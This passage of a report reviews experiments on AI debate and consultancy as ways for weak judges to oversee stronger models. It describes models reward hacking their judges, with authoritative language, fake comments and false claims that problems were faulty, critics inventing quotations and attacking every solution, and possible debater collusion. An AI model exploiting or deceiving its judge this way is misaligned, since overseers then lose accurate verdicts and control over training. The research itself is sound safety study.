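The two pairs that did not benefit met neither condition. Their critics were about as good as their judges. The critic's macro-F1 was 0.7 points higher than the judge's in the weaker Qwen pair and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. In all five pairs, models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone was not enough for a pair to benefit.

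To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict and noted whether it had worked through the solution itself. The judges that benefited from debate had done so in at least 88% of these transcripts after a consultancy and at least 91% after a debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the weaker Qwen judge in 67% and 53% respectively. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had said.

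Judges did just as well without the rebuttals, when they saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. On the pairs that benefited, they gave the same verdict either way 94–99% of the time. For judging, a developer could therefore save money by asking for one critique instead of a debate, though longer exchanges might still be useful for training. More computing power alone does not explain the gain on programming, because adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

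Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. The conditions failed together, so the study can't show whether either would matter alone. The models that benefited were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general capability.

### The mathematics results

In June 2026, the same researchers added competition mathematics in an updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in points. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's first statement, and "solution only" means it saw the solution without any arguments for or against it.

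| Task and models | Full debate | One critique | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Puzzles, Opus | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Programming, stronger Qwen pair | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Programming, gpt-oss | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Programming, weaker Qwen pair | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics, stronger Qwen pair | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
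| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics, weaker Qwen pair | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Debate now beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, including mathematics with gpt-oss, although it had failed to do so on programming with that model. But the mathematics results look weaker when debate is compared with showing the judge only the solution, as in the last column. The gpt-oss judge did no better after a debate than with the solution alone and did worse after a consultancy, so debate mostly avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy. For the stronger Qwen judge, debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the solution alone. On the puzzles, and on programming with the stronger Qwen pair, debate beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

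A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Macro-F1 gives a lower score to a judge who accepts nearly everything than to one who accepts half, even if both are guessing, and consultancy makes judges accept more. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 11 percentage points on the puzzles and 7.6 on programming with the stronger Qwen pair. In mathematics it was 5.0 points for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the stronger Qwen pair. All these gains were statistically significant, so macro-F1 didn't create the effect, though some gains look smaller when measured by accuracy.

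The update also casts doubt on whether judges meet the requirement to check the critic. The researchers now think judges are probably "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, although the judges were instructed to verify the solution themselves. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference may arise because critics make mistakes on harder questions. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots.

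This fits the original finding that, on the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer might have done almost as well by using the critic's verdict directly. Relying on the critic is reasonable when its verdicts are honest, but a judge who copies them has little protection when they aren't. The critics in these experiments had no incentive to mislead, and the commenter thought the set-up resembled an improved grader more than an adversarial debate. The study therefore shows that judges can benefit without hidden information, but gives weaker evidence that they can benefit by reasoning about a dispute.

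### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic needs to point to a specific error, but can't do so in an obfuscated argument because neither side can identify which of its many parts is false. Researchers at OpenAI came across this problem in 2020, in experiments where people debated counterintuitive physics questions.

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides its possible divisors, up to its square root, into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Alice and Bob can use a quick mathematical test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its divisors, and finding one could take far more computing time than either of them has.

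Bob can only guess which range to challenge, so he has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Whichever range he picks, Alice can divide it into 100 smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

If the judge accepts Alice's argument unless Bob finds the flaw, she wins at least 99% of the time with a false claim and every time with a true one. The gap between these rates is at most one percentage point, so by the formula for a model arguing alone, the judge is at most 50.5% accurate when true and false claims are equally common. The judge could instead reject any long argument that it can't check in full, but it would then also reject long arguments for true claims. In this example, Bob could solve the problem by showing the judge the quick test, but other questions may not have one.

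Michael and colleagues did not find this problem significant in their debates. Their debaters could read the whole story and quote from it, so a false claim about the plot could usually be found. Michael and colleagues expect harder questions to be a better test. Elasky and colleagues say the problem does not directly apply to their set-up, because the theory assumes a different structure of argument and specific differences in computing power.

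Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a response in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to give the probability that each part is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%, which fits his knowledge that one of them is false. Alice knows no more than he does about where the divisor is, so she cannot reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong.

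The design aims to let the honest side win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Alice's kind of argument is not stable, even when the number really is prime. If 100 independent claims must all hold, the conclusion has a 99% chance of being true when each claim has a probability of 99.99%, but only a 37% chance when each has a probability of 99%. Bob could therefore make a true conclusion look doubtful with estimates that are each off by only about one percentage point. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion changes little under such errors, for example one with several independent lines of support, and some true claims may have no such argument.

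## Whether models argue for a side they were given or one they chose

In most comparisons of debate with consultancy, the experimenters told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. A chatbot, by contrast, normally defends the answer it believes, or the one it expects people to approve of, and on many questions that answer is usually right. Roger (2024) therefore objected in *Open consultancy* that researchers were comparing debate with a needlessly weak alternative. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used the standard design, also say that a consultant with a 50% chance of being wrong is probably easy to beat.

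A protocol is called assigned if the experimenter picks the model's side, and open if the model picks it.

### A consultant that is usually right

The formula for a model arguing alone assumed that right and wrong answers were equally common. If the consultant instead picks the right answer a share $q$ of the time, then

$$\text{judge accuracy}=q\,p_C+(1-q)(1-p_I)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_I$ are still the chances that the judge accepts a right and a wrong answer. Take the earlier example, in which selecting arguments for persuasiveness raised $p_C$ from 0.90 to 0.95 and $p_I$ from 0.40 to 0.70.

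| Consultant is right | Judge accuracy before selection | Judge accuracy after selection | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| 90% of the time | 87% | 88.5% | 90% |

When the consultant is right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls by 2 points instead of 12.5, so most of the fall in the first row comes from assigning the consultant a side. If the consultant is right more than about 86% of the time, the same change in persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate. In the last row, the judge would do better by always accepting the consultant's answer.

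Letting the consultant choose which side to argue makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make the judge any better at catching them. The false positive rate still rises from 40% to 70% in every row, and the extra reward for a right answer still halves.

Letting a model choose its side may make its wrong answers harder to catch. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the AI consultant had chosen than against wrong answers it had been assigned. They suspect this is because models tend to choose wrongly on harder questions. For right answers, it made little difference whether the consultant had chosen the answer or been assigned it.

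### Whether choosing leads to honesty

Roger argues that open consultancy could be a useful way to get answers from a model that people don't trust, as well as a fairer baseline. The consultant picks a side and justifies it, the judge estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the estimate becomes the consultant's reward. After training, the developer takes the side the consultant picks without asking the judge.

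Let $c_C$ be how convincing the consultant can make the correct answer, and $c_I$ how convincing it can make the incorrect one. If the consultant has access to both numbers, training pushes it towards the correct answer whenever $c_C>c_I$. This holds even for a model disposed to deceive, because deception would get less reward. If the two numbers are equal, such a model could give the wrong answer every time, whereas a randomly assigned side would be right half the time. Roger replies that a developer who knew the numbers were equal for a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI. But developers often won't know which questions these are.

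Open consultancy could also beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose arguments for the truth are 0.2 points more convincing on average, but individual arguments vary with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who compares one argument from each side will pick the right side only about 56% of the time. A consultant that uses only the averages to choose the more convincing side will always choose the truth. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before taking a side. A model with an assigned side has less reason to show its calculation, because half the time the result would support its opponent.

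Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 debate study, disputed the assumption that truth is more convincing when a model argues alone. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a non-expert might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge has to compare them and can accept only one. The example with the erratic judge assumes instead that seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, but thought it was an empirical question when this would begin to matter.

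Another researcher, who had worked on the earlier experiments, replied to Roger that the 50% design was never meant for practical use. It gives debate and consultancy the same starting point, so that a difference in accuracy reflects what the judge learned. This researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model also picks the answer it expects to win with.

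### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid having to guess how often a model will choose the right answer, because they compare what it would earn by arguing for each side. If $p_C$ and $p_I$ now stand for the probabilities that the judge gives to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong, their measure, the agent score difference, is

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_C-\log p_I$$

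If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, or about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that the judge is no more likely to believe a truthful model than a lying one.

In their experiment on school mathematics, the researchers used a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the gap $p_C-p_I$. Debate scored far higher than consultancy, but it had a much smaller lead over a single argument, which the researchers used as a stand-in for RLHF.

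The researchers also turn the score into a prediction of which side a model would choose:

$$\text{chance of choosing the truth}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{ASD}/\beta}}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the model responds to reward. With the researchers' value of $\beta=1$, the model would choose the truth about 80% of the time in debates, 77% with a single argument and 57–59% in consultancies. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the model always chooses the side with the higher reward, so even consultancy's small positive score would be enough to make it choose the truth. This is close to Roger's argument. But the scores are averages, and a positive average can include questions on which lying earns more reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at a protocol's worst scores, because a single successful deception by a very capable system could be catastrophic.

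### Judges who follow a wrong choice

Kenton and colleagues studied open protocols, in which the model chooses its side, by reusing transcripts from their main experiment. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and kept the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. In the debates, they treated the copy defending that answer as having chosen its side and the other copy as assigned to oppose it. The model's choices were right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions where the judge could see everything, and 71% of questions with images.

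After consultancies, judges accepted the model's choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding a model when the judge accepts its choice would therefore barely favor right choices over wrong ones. After debates, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but accepted right ones slightly less often.

The small loss mattered because most choices were right. When 84% are right, losing one point of accuracy on them cancels a gain of about five points on the wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. So debate's consistent advantage with assigned sides disappeared when the model chose its side, even though judges still caught its mistakes more often after debate.

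Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that was known to get 75% of them right. They told participants that the model was usually right, but not always. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which did not improve accuracy overall but did help when the model's own answer was wrong. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong, whether or not the model gave advice on how to check them.

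Neither study fully tests Roger's proposal, because neither trained the model to choose the most convincing side. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy with this training would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY.

### Stronger consultants with a free choice

In the 2026 image experiment *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the consultant chose its own answers, but those answers still became less accurate as the consultant grew more powerful and the judge stayed frozen. Being assigned a side can't explain this drop, because the consultant could always have named the true class.

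The consultant in the image experiment knew more about the judge than the one in Roger's example. Roger's consultant cannot predict which arguments will work, so it does best to choose the side that is more convincing on average. The image consultant could calculate how the judge would respond to every set of cells, so it could find the rare cases where a false answer scored higher. Roger expected GPT-4-era models to be poor at predicting when a wrong answer would be easier to argue for. If better models predict this more accurately, letting them choose a side will protect the judge less.

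Wen and colleagues' models also chose their own answers, and people still accepted more wrong answers from them after the models were trained for approval. The objection to assigned sides therefore doesn't apply to that result, although the models answering reading questions had little chance of finding the right answers. Assigning sides probably exaggerated the drop in overall accuracy with stronger consultants in the classic comparison, but it doesn't explain why judges accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned what convinces them.

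### When both debaters are wrong

Assigning sides also made debate look better. In the QuALITY debates, the experimenters always gave one debater the right answer, so the judge only had to decide which debater had it. When models write their own answers, both answers may be wrong.

Elasky and Nakasako tested this case earlier in 2026, before their work with Goyal on critics. Two copies of a model each wrote a solution, then argued for two rounds, writing at the same time. The judge could accept both solutions, one of them or neither. In the consultancy used for comparison, the judge also saw two solutions, but the models defended them without responding to each other. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's arguments, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. The tasks were programming problems from BigCodeBench+, which automatic tests can mark, and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

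The largest difference came on the programming problems with the GPT-5 models. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 62% of the time after a consultancy but only 11% after a debate. The false positive rate was 30% when the judge saw only the solutions, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates.

Each debater confidently answered the other's objections, and Elasky and Nakasako think the judge took the dispute as a sign that one debater must be right. Consultancies had no such dispute, and the judge kept more of its initial doubt. They changed only 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave when shown the solutions alone. Debates changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

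A simpler explanation may be that judges tended to call both solutions correct, as preliminary data suggested. This is different from thinking that one solution must be correct, but either habit would cause many false positives when both are wrong. The headline figures can't show which habit mattered more.

The case was uncommon, since both GPT-5 solutions were right in 82% of the programming rounds. The scores may also be unreliable. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the original BigCodeBench's 1,140 problems and ambiguous instructions in 208. They cleaned up the benchmark for this experiment but later abandoned it because of the quality of its labels. If a faulty test fails two good programs, a judge who accepts them will seem to have made a mistake. This could have affected the 11% figure in particular, because mislabelled problems would tend to be concentrated in the rounds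 where both solutions counted as wrong.

The result appeared in more than one set-up, however. Across 16 comparisons, including some with one solution and a critic, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, about equally well in four and better in one. Showing the judge only the solutions generally worked at least as well as adding arguments.

The exception was the grid puzzles with one GPT-5 solution and best-of-4 selection of the speeches. Selection raised the judge's accuracy after debates from 72.6% to 80.1%, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, while accuracy after consultancies went from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the programming problems with one solution, selection slightly favoured consultancy. More persuasive speeches therefore helped debate on the grid puzzles, which were harder and on which the models disagreed more often, but not on the programming problems.

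### Critics that need no answer of their own

One remedy is to replace the second proposer with a critic that has no answer of its own to defend. The critic can also agree when the proposer is right, whereas the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debates had to attack right answers too. Elasky and colleagues gave their critic this option at Zachary Kenton's suggestion. They had dropped debates between two proposers partly because models judged only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

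The image experiment compared several rules for the opponent. If it only attacks, criticism costs it nothing, and the judge may become too doubtful of good answers. If it must name an answer before the models reveal any cells, it may do best to name the same one as the first agent. Neither agent then gains or loses from what the judge sees, so they have no reason to choose useful evidence. On ordinary digits, judges trained under this rule, who saw the cells but not the agents' answers, were only 58% accurate, compared with 92% when the opponent simply attacked. (These figures are for debates in which each agent chose its two cells in a single turn.)

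The researchers suggest letting the opponent name its answer only after all the cells are visible. Accuracy under this rule was 88%, still lower than with the simple attacker. They think the rule may be more useful in realistic debates, because the opponent can no longer criticize without also naming an answer, and both agents still have a reason to show evidence.

Letting the critic agree does not guarantee better verdicts. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, debates over a single solution also did worse than consultancy in most comparisons. Elasky and colleagues later got better results with some pairs of models, but they had also changed the models and the tasks, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement. Unless the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, it may only add another confident argument, and the judge may do better with the solution alone.

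## What happens when debaters are trained against the judge

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but did not train their debaters, while Wen and colleagues trained their models for approval without an opponent. The two studies also used different models and judges, so comparing them cannot show how much the opponent mattered. A closer test is to train the same model against the same judge twice, once alone and once with an opponent.

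Training also changes what counts as success. When the experimenter assigns the sides, only the judge's verdicts can become more accurate, but when a model writes its own answers, the developer mainly wants those answers to improve and uses the judge to improve them. The first training experiments measured judge accuracy, while those from 2026 focus on answer accuracy.

### Early training on the reading test

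Researchers at Anthropic (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions before a judge that could not see the story. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and a program checked the quotations. Each debater's reward was how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other one. In a second set-up, the researchers also trained the judge, using the answer key.

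The debaters learned to win more often, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge was probably learning to use the arguments. However, these figures average over debaters of different strengths, so they show the benefit of training the judge. The researchers found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy, and suspected the models of the time were not capable enough.

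Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters using a variant of direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely. At each turn of a practice debate, the model wrote two speeches and played out the rest of the debate from each. The better speech was the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

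For the judge, the researchers used GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts from two earlier studies. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant had not yet been trained to persuade it. A judge that agreed so often would have made consultancy look worse than necessary.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, although neither the debaters nor the judge was rewarded for accuracy. Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

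Training without an opponent neither helped nor hurt in this study, whereas Khan and colleagues' AI judge became less accurate as consultants improved. The fine-tuned judge may explain the difference. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which alone kept its accuracy below 60%.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two improved forms of consultancy to find out which part of a debate helps. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

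| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer, without either side responding to the other, accounted for seven of the nine points between the first and last rows. The judge also did just as well with one-round debates, in which neither side could reply. Refutation, which the 2018 theory depends on, seems to have contributed little.

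But training against an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though this decline was barely significant, and nearly all the quotes in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. GPT-4o, used as a judge without fine-tuning, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the fine-tuned judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed with it much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned, in part, what persuaded the fine-tuned judge specifically.

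### The same training with and without a critic

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues moved from assigned sides to open-ended answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

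Without a critic, the model's reward, $r$, is the share of the judge's eight votes in favour of its solution. In the debate version, a critic comments on the solution before the judge votes. The proposer, which wrote the solution, still receives $r$, and the critic receives $1-r$, so the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

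The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. In the invented example from the start of the report, where training raised the judge's approval from 64% to 82%, the MCC falls from 0.41 to 0.26. The MCC can fall because the judge accepts too many answers or rejects too many, and Kenton and colleagues treat a fall during training as the sign of reward hacking.

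Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell, and the model's accuracy on new problems peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. So with the same model and judge, the result resembled Wen and colleagues' when there was no critic and was closer to Khan and colleagues' when there was one.

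At its peak, accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit, reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary training on the judge's approval and training on the truth:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop. Comparing peaks also favors the version without a critic, since finding its peak required the answer key.

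The evidence comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Training also differed between the two versions. To keep debates stable, the researchers quartered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and only about half of each batch of training examples taught the model to write solutions. This gentler training may have caused some of the delay in reward hacking, but it would not easily explain the higher peak or the difference in what the models learned to write.

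Without a critic, the model learned to focus more on influencing the judge than on solving the problem. It took mathematical shortcuts, used authoritative language, sometimes declared a problem faulty, and added comments written as if by another participant. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model still took shortcuts and occasionally called the problem faulty, but the other habits did not appear, and the judge continued to check the solution step by step.

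Training without a critic also failed with models other than Gemini. Wang trained small models without an opponent against frozen judges in 12 combinations. On average, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judge's acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With two of the smallest judges, a model that started at 33% accuracy ended below 10%.

Kenton and colleagues also found a reason this kind of failure may spread easily. When they trained the model on the true answers, it did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller when they trained it on the judge's verdicts. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the specific problem. A trick that works on the judge once will probably work again, so a fairly small number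 of exploitable questions could have a large effect.

Simpler remedies did not work. In one, the judge chose between two solutions from the same model, much as people do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, hearing a case for each side had helped the judge, but one side always had the right answer. Asking the model for numbered steps of limited length also failed. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

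### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's level with a critique alone.

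In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no difference to verdicts, but they did not train their models. The rebuttal may have helped the weak judge in this experiment because that judge depended more on information from the stronger model, and because the critic's claims had become less reliable.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weak judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it used emphatic and accusing language of its own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after a rebuttal, which Kenton and colleagues consider tentative evidence for longer debates.

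In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as with normal instructions. By the end, the model was solving the problems despite the instruction, presumably because this earned reward more easily than defending an error. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. Peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with normal instructions, but the judge's verdicts were worse because the critic kept inventing errors.

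These results are only weak evidence that debate can correct a dishonest model. Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so debate did not cause the recovery, although accuracy again peaked higher and the judge was more robust with a critic. Training can also override an instruction in a prompt much more easily than a goal the model has already learned. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild.

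Debate also assumes that the two models compete to win. They could instead collude to fool the judge, with the critic not pointing out errors. Kenton and colleagues plan to avoid this by starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and rewarding each for beating the other, so that collusion does not develop during training. This would not help a developer whose starting models were already misaligned enough to collude.

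### How the critic exploited the judge

The good results depended on a limit on what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without that limit, the critic's comments kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge gave too much weight to long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

They therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward when it wrote more. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning. All three limits kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

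The critic has an advantage because it speaks second. It can read the whole solution and look for whatever will most trouble the judge, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any criticism. When both sides write at the same time, neither has this advantage in the first round. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in the imbalance, because a solution has to be very convincing to earn a high reward. But as well as finding real flaws, the critic won by using bold type and capitals, quibbling about wording, and insisting that the judge must reject the solution.

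One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved like critics told to find the strongest case against the solution. The reward affected its behavior more than the prompt did, as it had with the proposer that was told to give wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models, training debaters will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Word limits work, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge who could not find it alone. Carro and colleagues likewise call debate training promising but judge exploitation an unsolved problem.

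A further experiment suggests that a better critic may not be enough. The researchers froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It had trouble convincing the judge, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

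### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

A second team trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026. Kenton and colleagues describe the experiment as concurrent work that found higher accuracy but also worsening reward hacking. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters acted as proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longer of two debate formats, the proposer could rebut the critique, and the critic then had the last word.

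The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every version. The gain was largest with correctness as the reward, smaller with the two forms of debate, and smallest with a proposer alone. But in the longer debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It would often agree with the proposer at first, then attack the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

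These two results are compatible because a judge can become less accurate and still train the proposer just as well. What the proposer learns depends mostly on how much more reward a right answer earns than a wrong one. The team compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so if the judge lowered all eight rewards equally, the change cancelled out.

The following invented numbers show how this could happen when 70% of the proposer's answers are right.

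| | Before the critic learns to attack everything | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 35% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 60% | 5% |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 53% |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The judge now rejects most correct answers, and its accuracy is only slightly above 50%. But a right answer still earns 0.30 more than a wrong one, so the proposer's incentive to be right is unchanged. The MCC barely changes because its numerator is proportional to this difference. The MCC is therefore a better guide than accuracy to what a model will learn from a judge, at least when the critic makes the judge harsher on right and wrong answers alike.

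A proposer trained against a critic learns nothing if the critic wins every time, because right and wrong answers then get the same reward. Training will make the proposer worse if unfounded critiques lower the reward for right answers more than for wrong ones. Either problem could have contributed to the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

The accuracy curves come from one training run per set-up, and the team had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone, so the ranking of the methods is tentative. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model had more room to improve at both solving and criticising.

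The critic's behaviour is more convincing evidence than the ranking. It also appeared, though more slowly, when the Qwen model was the judge, and it resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw. The Qwen team attributes this behaviour to the rules of the game, since the critic got no reward for honesty and always spoke last. The team suggests penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Neither change is certain to work, because fixing one exploit may lead to another.

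### Whether the critic needs training

Given the problems with trained critics, a developer might prefer a critic that only follows its instructions and never learns from the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this idea in 2026 using best-of-N selection instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

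With all these estimates, the researchers could calculate what would happen if either side chose its best option from any number of attempts. If both could choose perfectly, the proposer would pick the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

$$\max_a\ \min_c\ J(a,c)$$

Here $J(a,c)$ is the judge's estimate for solution $a$ after reading critique $c$. The method costs about $500 per question for the Claude model alone, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions. They came from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

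On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone raised that approval but made the chosen solutions less accurate. With a critic added, accuracy instead rose as selection became stronger. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. A round of rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

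The researchers let the proposer reason for longer, to match the length of the debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so its benefit there was not simply due to more text. On the proofs, extra reasoning was more useful than debate.

Selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A follow-up analysis suggests that having many critiques helped mainly because averaging over them gave a steadier estimate of each solution's quality. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

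Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, because the method would miss small effects. The questions may also have been too easy, or the selection too weak, for a stronger critic to be necessary. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they included an input on which the program failed.

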